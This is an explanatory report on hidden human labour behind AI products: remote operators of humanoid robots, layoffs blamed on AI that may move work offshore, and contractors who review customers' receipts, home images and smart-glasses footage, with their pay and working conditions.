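Humanoid robots have relied much more on direct control. The operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and software turns the operator's hand movements into movements of the robot's arms. Other software may keep the robot balanced. Each session also records how a person does the task, which helps train the robot to do it alone.

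The company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, in October 2025, for $20,000 upfront or $499 a month. It said NEO would open doors, fetch things and switch off lights by itself. For chores the robot could not do alone, owners could book a 1X "Expert" to guide it remotely. 1X told buyers about the operators, and owners had to approve each session, so this was not impersonation. A visitor to the house might still not realise that a person was watching through the robot's cameras.

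Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch and saw it do nothing on its own. With a human operator in control, it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told her the robot would do most chores by itself when it reached homes in 2026, though not always well. Stern tested a robot that was not yet on sale, so her experience is evidence of how much work 1X had left, but not of what NEO can do in late 2026.

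1X has a strong reason to automate because its subscription costs $499 a month. If an owner booked an operator for an hour a day, wages alone would come to $450 for 30 hours at $15 an hour.

Tesla was less clear with audiences about its humanoid robot, Optimus. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, and added only afterwards that it could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. People remotely controlled much of what the robots did, but Tesla did not announce this from the stage. When a guest asked, one robot said that a human was assisting it.

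At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocked over some water bottles, raised its hands to its head as if taking off a headset, and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that its remote operator had taken off the headset without disconnecting first. This is the most likely explanation, though the video does not show the operator. The following month, Musk told investors that Optimus was still in development and not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

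## When jobs cut in the name of AI go to outsourced workers

Employers also cite automation to explain job cuts. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that a voice bot would take over the work of 45 customer service staff. In August it apologised and let them keep their jobs. Another employer in the same position might have hired a cheaper team in Manila and said nothing. Its investors would believe that software had taken over the work, when people abroad were doing part of it.

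The research firm Forrester predicted that half of AI-attributed layoffs would end in roughly this way, with the jobs going to outsourced workers. Each of the best-known cases fits only part of this pattern, and there is good evidence that AI has also taken work away from outsourced staff.

### From the layoff to the outsourced job

Suppose an insurer has 100 people answering calls. It announces that a chatbot will do most of their work and dismisses 80 of them, but the chatbot settles only half the calls. The remaining 20 people can handle another 20%. The other 30% pile up, and some callers ring again, which makes the queue longer.

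The insurer now needs at least 30 more people quickly. Rehiring its former staff would mean paying the old wages and admitting a mistake. It may instead advertise for "customer experience specialists" at lower pay, or sign a contract with an outsourcing company. Either way, software has replaced 50 people and cheaper workers have replaced 30, but the insurer has told everyone that AI replaced all 80.

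Employers often announce such cuts before the software can do the work. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune that when headlines attribute layoffs to AI, the companies have usually said only that they expect AI to cover the work. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*).

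Other layoffs can look the same from outside, but some employers planned to move the work abroad whether or not an AI system failed. In 2026 the telecoms company Telstra, National Australia Bank and the retailers Officeworks and Woolworths all cut jobs in Australia while adding jobs overseas, mainly in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to the University of Sydney's *Australia risks losing its corporate brain to offshoring* (2026).

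Other employers cut jobs to pay for AI. The software company Atlassian said in March 2026 that removing 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to a Financial Times analysis republished by The Irish Times. The workers who lost those jobs may have done work that no AI system was meant to take over.

AI does sometimes replace people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the Financial Times that this is already happening in customer service, and cited the 4,000 support jobs that Salesforce cut in September 2025 as an example.

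| Reason for the layoff | What AI does afterwards | Who does the old tasks a year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fell short | Less than the employer expected | Software, plus rehired or cheaper workers |
| Planned offshoring | Little or nothing | Workers abroad |
| Paying for AI | Possibly something unrelated | Remaining staff, or nobody |
| Real replacement | Most of the old tasks | Software |

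Timing helps to tell these apart. If a company was already hiring abroad long before it installed the AI, a disappointing AI system cannot have started the hiring. But one company can have several reasons. Oracle cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 as it spent more on AI. A strategist who lost her job there told the Financial Times that the company had also pressured staff to use AI and so to train their own replacement.

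### Two disputes at Commonwealth Bank

American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the bank's 45 job cuts were half of a round of 90. The bank said its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that members of the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

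Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week is not much work for 45 people. If they each worked 38 hours a week, they would have had to spend 51 minutes on every call. At ten minutes a call, the bot was doing the work of about nine people. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, in which case it cut jobs based on a forecast.

The bank admitted an "error" and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts, admits error*. The workers could stay in their jobs, move to another part of the bank or take redundancy.

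This case is a well-documented example of the first half of the sequence, from the cut to the backlog. It doesn't show the second half, because the bank offered the workers their old jobs back in the same country. Their union had members who could contradict the bank's call figures and a tribunal where it could challenge them. A company whose staff had neither could more easily have gone ahead with the cuts and outsourced the remaining calls. The case is also a poor guide to what voice bots can do in late 2026, because the technology has improved a great deal.

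The bank's hiring in India was the subject of a separate dispute, though people often connect it with the 45 jobs. In June 2025 the bank announced 283 job cuts in its technology and retail banking teams. The Finance Sector Union counted almost 70 jobs advertised at the bank's Indian subsidiary with the same titles as roles the bank had recently cut in Australia.

The bank first denied that any of the 283 jobs were moving overseas, then acknowledged a link in some cases, according to Ell's *CBA under pressure over redundancies*. The bank's review found that jobs in India were replacing two of the 283, and the bank withdrew 30 job advertisements there, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account*. Robbie's *These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny* (2025) reports that the Commission found the bank had not been fully transparent.

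The number of jobs that moved is probably between two and 70. Matching titles are weak evidence that a job moved, because a large bank is nearly always advertising for software engineers somewhere. But the bank's count of direct replacements is too narrow. If it cuts ten engineers in Sydney and hires ten in India for a different team, that count leaves them out.

According to the union, the bank's Indian workforce almost doubled to 5,630 between 2022 and 2024, while its Australian workforce shrank by 4%. That growth came before the voice bot dispute, so it looks like planned offshoring. Outsource Accelerator reported that Matt Comyn, the chief executive, said AI's full potential was "many years away" and acknowledged that many of 2,000 recent hires were in India.

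The bank's 2026 cuts fit the whole sequence more closely. The bank reportedly blamed a new round partly on "workflow automation", and the Finance Sector Union says similar roles then reappeared in job advertisements in India. The union counted nearly 800 job cuts at the bank that year. So far this is only the union's account of an open dispute, and it includes no evidence that an automated system fell short before the advertisements appeared.

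### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its new AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. According to OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

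The figure of 700 works out at about 3,300 conversations per agent per month, or roughly three minutes of working time for each. An agent could keep that up if most chats were short, or by handling several at once. But the announcement counts conversations the assistant held, which may include some that a person had to finish, so it does not give the automation rate.

Klarna also did not say that it had dismissed 700 people because of the assistant. The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024) notes that the company laid off about that many in 2022, citing inflation and economic uncertainty. Klarna's press office told Shibu, a reporter at Entrepreneur, that those layoffs and the assistant were unconnected. The dates support Klarna, since the layoffs came well over a year before the assistant. The claim that Klarna fired 700 people for a chatbot and then had to take them back combines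 two different events.

Klarna stopped hiring except in engineering in December 2023, and it reduced its customer service workforce as it turned to AI. By August 2025 it had rehired some human customer service staff, according to Information Age. Nobody can say whether this fits Forrester's prediction without knowing how many people came back, where they work and what they earn. The rehiring also doesn't prove that the AI assistant failed, because a company could leave two-thirds of its chats to software and still find that it had kept too few people for the rest.

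### Amazon's job postings

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. For *Amazon says layoffs are due to AI. The data says offshoring*, the website Bloomberry examined every Amazon job posting since 2020. It found that the share of postings in lower-cost countries rose from about 11% in early 2020 to 20% in 2023 and nearly 28% in the latest data. The largest increases between 2020 and 2025 were in India, Mexico, Brazil and Japan, and the largest falls included those in the United States, Britain and Canada.

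The offshore share of Amazon's job postings can rise without any growth abroad. If Amazon had posted 11 offshore jobs and 89 others in 2020, it could raise the offshore share to 28% by cutting the 89 to 28. Bloomberry did find growth in India, Mexico and Brazil, so cuts elsewhere don't explain the whole increase, but the jump from 11% to 28% exaggerates how many jobs Amazon added in those countries. Postings also don't always lead to hires, and Bloomberry counted all of Amazon's postings, while the layoffs affected corporate staff.

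More than half of the increase had happened by 2023, well before these layoffs. That suggests Amazon had long been shifting where it hires, rather than rushing to replace AI that had disappointed. Bloomberry concedes that it is "almost impossible to prove" that a developer in Bangalore replaced one in Seattle.

The headline is also unfair to Amazon in one respect, because the company never claimed that AI was already doing the work of the people who left. Amazon said it made the October cuts to reduce bureaucracy and free up resources, including for AI. It also attributed the January cuts to bureaucracy, not AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*.

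### What became of Forrester's prediction

Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, published in late 2025, predicted that employers would "quietly" reverse half of the layoffs they had blamed on AI, by refilling the jobs abroad or for less pay. Some people have since repeated this prediction as a finding, or wrongly credited it to Bloomberg.

The wording of some coverage made the mistake easy to make. A summary line in ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* said companies "are rehiring" by outsourcing or at lower pay. Forrester's own press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, raised the figure to "over half" and said the predictions "reveal" it.

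With less than a month of 2026 left, no public count of reversed layoffs exists to test the prediction. American employers attributed about 142,000 announced job cuts to AI between January and November 2026. If half of those jobs quietly returned, as predicted, that would be about 71,000 from this year's cuts alone. Employers announced about 21,000 of the cuts in November and have hardly had time to carry them out, let alone reverse them.

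Several surveys bear on parts of the prediction:

| Source | Who or what it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, a staffing company | 2,000 hiring managers | 29% of companies had rehired for the exact roles they had cut |
| Orgvue, a maker of workforce-planning software | British business leaders | 39% had cut staff because of AI, and more than half admitted acting rashly |
| Gartner, a research firm | 321 customer service leaders, October 2025 | 20% had cut agents because of AI |
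| Visier, a workforce analytics firm | 2.4 million workers at 142 companies | Former employers rehired 5.3% of the people they dismissed |

Robert Half's 29% is the most direct evidence of companies reversing AI layoffs. About 40% of the managers said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38% had underestimated the need for people to check quality, according to TechSpot. But the 29% is not directly comparable with Forrester's half, because it is a share of companies rather than of layoffs. A company that cut 200 people and rehired five counts as one that rehired. TechSpot also does not say whether the 29% includes companies that never cut anyone because of AI.

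Orgvue asked about regret, and an employer can regret a layoff without reversing it. If 39% cut staff and slightly more than half of those admitted acting rashly, then about a fifth of all the leaders surveyed regretted their cuts. ITPro, which reported the survey, gave neither its sample size nor the exact question. Forrester also says that 55% of companies that cut staff for AI regretted it. That is close enough to Orgvue's result that both figures may come from the same survey, so citing both could count the same evidence twice. Robert Half and Orgvue also have a commercial interest in employers worrying about cutting too many people, though that does not make their numbers wrong.

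Visier's 5.3% can't be compared directly with the half that Forrester predicted. Visier's figure counts only people who return to their old employer, whereas under Forrester's prediction many of the new workers would be different people in another country. Visier's figure also includes people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

Gartner expects that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles, according to HCAMag's *When AI redundancies backfire*. This forecast is easier to fulfil than Forrester's, because a company counts if it rehires just one team. If only 20% of companies made such cuts, as in Gartner's survey, the forecast means that about one company in ten will rehire.

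The surveys therefore make it likely that many employers have reversed some cuts. They do not support the predicted figure of half, and none of the four results in the table shows where the new workers live or what they earn. The evidence for the offshore part of the prediction is mainly individual cases. One of Forrester's cases was Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, which ITPro describes as largely run by remote Indian workers, but the evidence does not support a claim that strong.

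### How many layoffs do employers blame on AI?

The usual source for figures on US layoffs attributed to AI is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 142,393 of these, or 21%, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. A year earlier the share was less than 5%. AI-attributed cuts rose to 2.6 times their previous number, and their share rose even more because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons.

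The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May and 14,029 in June, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). In October it was about 1,300 at most, and in November it was 20,992. A few large employers can change the total for a whole month, so the increase from October to November does not mean that AI systems became 16 times better at replacing people.

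Procter & Gamble was probably the main company behind November's AI-attributed job cuts. The Ohio-based company said it would use automation to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That month, consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, the most in any month since at least 2012, and Ohio had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year before. If Challenger recorded the plan under AI, Procter & Gamble may account for most of the month's cuts attributed to AI. Many of those jobs still exist, and it is uncertain whether machines will be ready to do them by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at Challenger, said consumer products makers and insurers were now tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

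Employers have reasons to blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, argued in January 2026 that citing AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak demand or overhiring. Ben May, its director of global macro research, suspected some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story", as quoted by CBS News. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that she did not find the big layoff announcements credible. She thinks AI's main effect so far has been to let companies hire fewer people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said there is "some AI washing" of layoffs alongside real displacement, according to Fortune.

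But investors do not reliably reward these announcements. The Financial Times found that fewer than half of those made in the past year led to a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, companies that cited AI did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Many of them were software companies that investors already considered threatened by AI, so the announcements may not be why they did worse.

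Economists have also looked for AI's effects in national statistics. Oxford Economics reasoned that if AI were replacing many workers, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and found that it generally was not. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson disagrees. He calculated that American productivity rose 2.7% in 2025 and attributes part of the increase to AI. He had earlier found a 13% relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

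The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, tracked how fast the mix of occupations in the United States was changing and how long people from AI-exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Neither measure changed unusually between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and March 2026. In another study, nearly 90% of several thousand executives in four countries said AI had not affected employment at their companies over three years.

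These results are good evidence against mass unemployment caused by AI, but they cannot show whether employers are telling the truth about particular layoffs. Oxford Economics estimates that between 1.5 and 1.8 million Americans lose their jobs in any given month. The AI-attributed cuts of 2026 averaged about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of that total. Even if AI really caused all of them, the effect would be too small to stand out in the national figures. The figures also cannot be used to distinguish automation from outsourcing, since a support job disappears from American statistics in the same way whether a chatbot or a worker in Manila takes it over.

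### When AI replaces the outsourced workers first

In 2025 MIT researchers reported that companies using generative AI were mostly keeping their own staff and cancelling contracts with outsourcing firms and outside agencies, almost the reverse of what Forrester had predicted. The companies they studied had cut between $2 million and $10 million from outsourcing budgets, according to Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs*. "Jobs most impacted were already low priority or outsourced," one of the researchers, Aditya Challapally, told Axios.

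Outsourced work can be easier to cut than in-house jobs, even though software saves less when it replaces low-paid workers. A company can let a contract expire without paying redundancy money or announcing a layoff. Outsourced work also tends to consist of standard tasks with written instructions, which are easier to hand over to software. One company in the MIT study reportedly saved $8 million a year with a tool that cost $8,000, but a thousandfold return is not typical. The 2025 study also predates the sharp rise in AI-attributed layoffs.

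Call centres also appear to be losing work, according to more recent figures. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by Revelio Labs in October 2026, puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after no year-on-year falls from 2009 until then. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

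Revelio found that before ChatGPT appeared, call-centre employment in middle-income countries rose in step with other office work. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. Call-centre employment in these countries should be growing if companies were simply moving the work to cheaper places. The growth in other office work makes a general economic slump an unlikely cause and AI a likely one, though Revelio has not shown that chatbots took over particular jobs.

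Only 10.8% of workers who leave these call centres for another job move up into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines appears to be an exception. Its contact centre and business process companies employed 1.68 million people, up 4%, according to a June 2026 count by their trade association reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). They added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). In August, the headline of *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) described overseas call centre employment as "still skyrocketing".

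Growth of 4% is healthy but not rapid. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports a larger increase, with the Philippine call centre sector nearly doubling since 2016 to 2 million workers. That is close to the 1.9 million people in the country's whole outsourcing industry, which also includes software and other services. Much of the increase came before companies had chatbots good enough to replace workers.

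In July 2026, the Philippine outsourcing industry's main association lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, so the workforce could end up smaller than in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the association expects revenue to grow by 5.3% and employment by 3.6% in 2026. The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in *The Straits Times* that the old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year. Part of the reduction therefore corrects a target that was already too high.

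Some job losses in the Philippines may also be missing from the headlines. Employers there can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Workers allege that the American outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people after Verizon ended a contract. These workers may still count as employed, depending on how companies report their numbers.

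### How both can happen at once

An American company might have 1,000 support workers, 600 in Ohio and 400 in Manila. If AI takes over a fifth of the work, the company needs only 800 people. It could then keep 350 in Ohio and increase the Manila team to 450.

Total employment has fallen by 200, as in Revelio's global figures, while employment in the Philippines has grown, as its trade association reports. Ohio has lost 250 jobs, which the company publicly attributes to AI. That is mostly true, because software took over the work of 200 people. But the company also moved 50 jobs to Manila and blamed AI for those too, which is AI washing.

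In this example the AI worked as planned, so offshoring after a layoff attributed to AI does not prove that the AI failed. If the AI had handled a tenth of the work instead of a fifth, the company would have needed 900 people. It might then have hired another 100 in Manila, and only those jobs would have gone through the whole sequence Forrester described.

AI can also directly increase demand for offshore workers. In a study cited by Punongbayan, AI assistance helped support workers solve 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If an inexperienced worker with an AI assistant can do what once took an experienced one, a company has less reason to pay for experience at home. Lower prices may also persuade companies to offer phone support where they used to offer none. Economists compare this to a pattern first noticed in the 19th century, when more efficient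 steam engines increased the total amount of coal burned. This is only a possibility for support work, because after a 15% productivity gain, demand has to grow by 15% just to keep the same number of people employed.

The MIT finding also fits, because companies can cancel outsourcing contracts for one kind of work and sign new ones for another. A retailer might stop paying an outsourcing firm to answer "where is my parcel?" because a chatbot now does it, then hire the same firm to handle angry customers whom the chatbot could not satisfy.

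The evidence only partly supports Casilli's view that AI leads employers to replace workers with lower-paid ones. This happens, but call centre employment has fallen in poorer countries as well as rich ones, which suggests that software is also doing a growing share of the work. That share has probably increased since the 2025 surveys, because the software is now much better.

### What data would settle it

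To find out where the work went, a researcher would have to track the same tasks before and after a layoff, even if the tasks moved to another company or country. Payroll records track workers rather than tasks, and job advertisements track neither. For call centres, the necessary records already exist, because phone systems log who or what answered each call and outsourcing firms invoice for their hours.

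A researcher with these records for a year before a layoff and two years after it could examine what replaced the workers. If the number of calls stayed level while paid hours fell at both the company and its contractors, software replaced people. If contractors' hours were already climbing before the company installed the AI, the company was offshoring anyway. If those hours began to climb only after the AI missed its target and a backlog formed, the layoff followed Forrester's pattern. The researcher would also need to compare the company with similar ones that had not cut jobs in the name of AI, because calls can rise for ordinary reasons, such as a new product or a bank's interest rate change.

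Companies have little reason to hand over such records, and governments have begun by asking simpler questions. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file the legally required notice of a mass layoff whether automation or AI contributed to it. The answer is still the employer's own explanation, like those that Challenger counts, but it goes to a government office. A company that credits AI when it talks to investors but answers "no" on the form could be asked to explain the contradiction.

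The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill introduced by senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, would require major companies to report regularly to the Department of Labor on jobs cut because of AI and on related hiring. These reports would give better totals than press announcements do, and would show some cases where companies reversed the cuts. But they would miss many cases of outsourcing if a company could report 80 jobs cut because of AI and leave out the 30 people its new contractor hired abroad.

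The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill would require employers to notify the government before moving call centre work overseas. Combining these notices with companies' reports of AI job cuts would show which companies had blamed AI for a cut and then sent similar work abroad a few months later. But a company that cut staff at home while its longtime contractor added people in Manila might not consider that a move. To catch such cases, reports would have to include contractors' hours by country and type of work.

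## What hidden work does to the workers and to customers' data

When a chatbot transfers a call to a contractor in Manila, the contractor also receives the caller's name and account details, which they need to handle the call. The caller can hear that a person is involved, but people who photograph a receipt or ask their smart glasses a question usually get the answer from software and have no reason to suspect that a stranger may also see the picture.

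Hidden workers have often signed agreements not to talk about their jobs. These agreements protect customers' secrets but also make it harder for workers to complain about low pay or disturbing material.

### From a pair of glasses to a screen in Nairobi

When someone wearing Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses asks, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", the glasses take a picture and send it to Meta's servers, where an AI model produces an answer. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, Meta passes a portion of these exchanges to contractors in low-wage countries, such as Kenya, to rate whether the answer was accurate or useful. The contractors see the plant and whatever else was in the frame, though Meta says it first filters the images, which includes blurring faces and number plates.

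The wearer consents by accepting Meta's terms, but someone standing behind the plant has not accepted them. *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) explains that these terms let Meta keep the image, train its AI on it and show it to people. But Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", according to a lawsuit described in *Feeding the beast* (Hong, 2026).

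The glasses may activate when nobody has said "Hey Meta". Wearers originally had to add "look and tell me" before the assistant would use the camera, but since late 2024 it has inferred from the question whether it needs a picture. UploadVR says this change made accidental pictures far more likely. The filter may also miss a face or leave a bank card readable, and a contractor may copy the image if the workplace makes that possible. Photos and videos that wearers take deliberately do not go to contractors.

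The contractors rate answers that the wearer has already received, so the human share of the service can be zero even when strangers see customers' pictures.

### Expensify's receipts in 2017

Expensify, an American company that handles business expenses, had a feature, SmartScan, that turned a photographed receipt into an expense entry. People transcribed some of the receipts. According to The Outline, Rochelle LaPlante, a campaigner for online workers, wrote on Twitter on 23 November 2017 that she was looking at someone's Uber receipt on Mechanical Turk, with the passenger's full name and the pick-up and drop-off addresses. She wondered whether SmartScan's users knew about this.

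Expensify said it had been testing a new service, Private SmartScan, that would let client companies hire their own transcribers on Mechanical Turk. According to techyes (2017), the test began on 20 September with receipts from Expensify's own employees. On 15 November Expensify added 10% of non-paying users' receipts that needed human review, but showed them only to its existing transcribers. A week later it opened receipts to all "vetted" Mechanical Turk workers, and LaPlante's post appeared the next day.

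The company's chief executive, David Barrett, said the test affected less than 0.00004% of users, none of them paying customers, according to Quartz. Business Insider reported the figure as about one customer in 25,000, which is 0.004%, 100 times as high. Barrett probably wrote the fraction 0.00004 and added a percent sign.

Expensify also said that the several hundred receipts in the last stage belonged to three of its employees, and that everyone who saw user data had accepted a binding confidentiality agreement. Big Tech Question (2017) doubted both statements, finding it odd that so many recent receipts came from three people and asking why people without Mechanical Turk access could see them.

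In his second blog post, Barrett acknowledged that Expensify had used Mechanical Turk as far back as 2009 and had replaced it in 2012 with a private workforce. People had therefore been reading customers' receipts for years before the test, and would have continued without it. The argument over the test drew attention away from this practice, which affected more people. A confidentiality agreement reduces the risk that the workers will misuse a receipt, but customers do not learn from it that the workers exist.

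### The Roomba pictures

Pringle (2023) reports that in 2020 iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, asked employees and paid volunteers to run test machines in their homes. The machines' cameras recorded the rooms, and people labelled the images so that the software could learn to recognise objects. According to an IBM blog post, iRobot said it had shared more than two million images with the data company Scale AI.

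Some of the gig workers in Venezuela who labelled the images posted them in online groups. One picture showed a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review obtained fifteen of the images and published its investigation in December 2022. iRobot confirmed that the pictures were genuine and said the workers had broken a non-disclosure agreement, according to Slashdot's *Intimate Photos By Roomba Vacuums Leaked Online*. iRobot also said it would end its relationship with the company responsible for the leak.

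The testers had signed agreements that their recordings would go back to iRobot for training, according to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*. But nearly a dozen of them later told MIT Technology Review (2023) that they felt misled. One, called Greg, had expected his machine to collect data to improve its AI. He did not believe he had agreed to let low-paid contractors around the world see everything its camera captured.

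Greg's reading of the agreement was reasonable, because "training an AI" suggests to most people a computer processing files. iRobot could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a sentence saying that people at other companies would look at the pictures. The leak was a separate failure that better wording would not have stopped.

### Footage from Meta's glasses in 2026

On 27 February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contract workers in Kenya were seeing private moments recorded by Meta's glasses, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026). The reporters had spoken to more than 30 employees of Sama, an American outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi (PiunikaWeb, 2026). "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said (Fortune, 2026). Workers described people undressing,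 using the toilet and having sex, and said bank cards were sometimes visible.

Meta does not deny that people review material from the glasses. It told Hong that it may review data from Meta AI to improve its products, as many other companies do, and that it takes steps to remove identifying information. The dispute is about whether Meta told customers clearly enough about this review and whether its filters work. The workers are better witnesses than Meta on how well the filters work because they saw the material that got through.

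Unlike in the Roomba case, no images are known to have leaked. Sama did not let reviewers bring recording devices into the building. The newspapers learned what was in the footage from workers' descriptions, which may have been the only way for the public to find out.

Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later. On 16 April Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that in November Sama told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits.

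Customers got a little more control. In March, UploadVR reported that users of Meta AI could not opt out of human review. Apple had made review of Siri recordings opt-in after a similar scandal in 2019, and Google let Gemini users opt out. By November, owners of Meta's glasses could turn off a setting called "Store visual data from AI experiences", Komando reports. The setting covers only pictures, and Meta still keeps voice interactions.

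Bystanders cannot change that setting. On 31 August the plaintiffs in an American lawsuit filed against Meta in March expanded the case to include people whom the glasses had recorded without their knowledge. The plaintiffs argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let workers overseas look at the pictures. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

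European regulators have taken a similar view of the company's duties. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Statement on Smart glasses*, adopted in October 2026, a wearer who shares a video only with a relative is exempt from the EU's main privacy law. The maker or AI provider is not exempt if it decides why and how to process the images, and it should not rely on wearers to inform the people they film. That advice is sensible because wearers have probably never heard of the review process and so cannot explain it.

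### Pay and working conditions

In 2015, workers on the online marketplace CrowdFlower checked whether software had correctly transcribed voice commands to Samsung phones. The Outline reports that they earned one cent for every ten recordings. Someone who checked a recording every six seconds without a break would have made 60 cents an hour.

In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama employees who labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI was paying Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, at least six times that take-home pay. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that workers could take home up to $3.74 an hour. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour before tax, so the lower-paid labellers were earning roughly the minimum for an ordinary office job.

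Companies often buy such work through one or more other companies. Amazon's cloud business, for example, offers a service called Augmented AI that lets customers hire reviewers from recommended vendors such as Cogito and iMerit. The Dutch research group SOMO found that such platforms do not appear to screen these vendors for working conditions, according to Tech Policy Press. A programmer can therefore add human reviewers to a product without learning what they earn.

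The work can also expose reviewers to things that customers meant to keep private. In 2025 four contract workers hired by Meta through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier told Business Insider that they had read people's conversations with Meta's chatbot. Fortune (2025) reports that they saw explicit photographs and highly personal confessions, and said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in those of its competitors. Four people are too few to establish how common such data was across Meta's projects, but they had worked for several clients and could compare them.

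The evidence of psychological harm is better. For a 2025 report, the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm, including depression, insomnia and post-traumatic stress. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people who have suffered may be more willing to talk, so the figures can't show how common such harm is among these workers. But the number of cases makes it hard to dismiss the complaints as isolated.

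Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data worker, has described being paid to write intimate messages to strangers under invented identities. He came to suspect that he was training an AI companion or standing in for one, but he could not find out which because his employer did not tell him. If customers thought they were confiding in a machine, he was impersonating one, but his suspicion does not prove that they thought so.

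Employers monitor this work closely, as Builder.ai did with its outside programmers. Some controls on workers protect customers. Sama's ban on recording devices made it harder to copy footage from the glasses, while someone who labels pictures at home can photograph the screen. A company that cares about its customers' privacy may therefore have to restrict its workers more. It could avoid some of these restrictions by collecting fewer intimate pictures.

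### Does concealment itself harm the workers?

Critics of hidden labour often argue that concealment makes these conditions worse. They say that customers will not value human work they do not know about, that the workers get no credit for it, and that the workers will find it hard to organise because nobody knows they exist. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim about pay is the weakest. Customers do not set the wages, though a customer who thinks software reads receipts will not ask what the human readers earn. The businesses that paid a cent for ten recordings knew people were listening to the recordings. Amazon openly advertised Mechanical Turk as human labour, and its workers still earned pennies per task. They had little bargaining power because a buyer could give the task to someone else in another country.

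Concealment could still keep wages down in the long run, which is the effect Shestakofsky described. Customers who don't know about the workers can't press the company to pay them better, just as shoppers can press a clothing brand to improve its factories only if they know it has factories.

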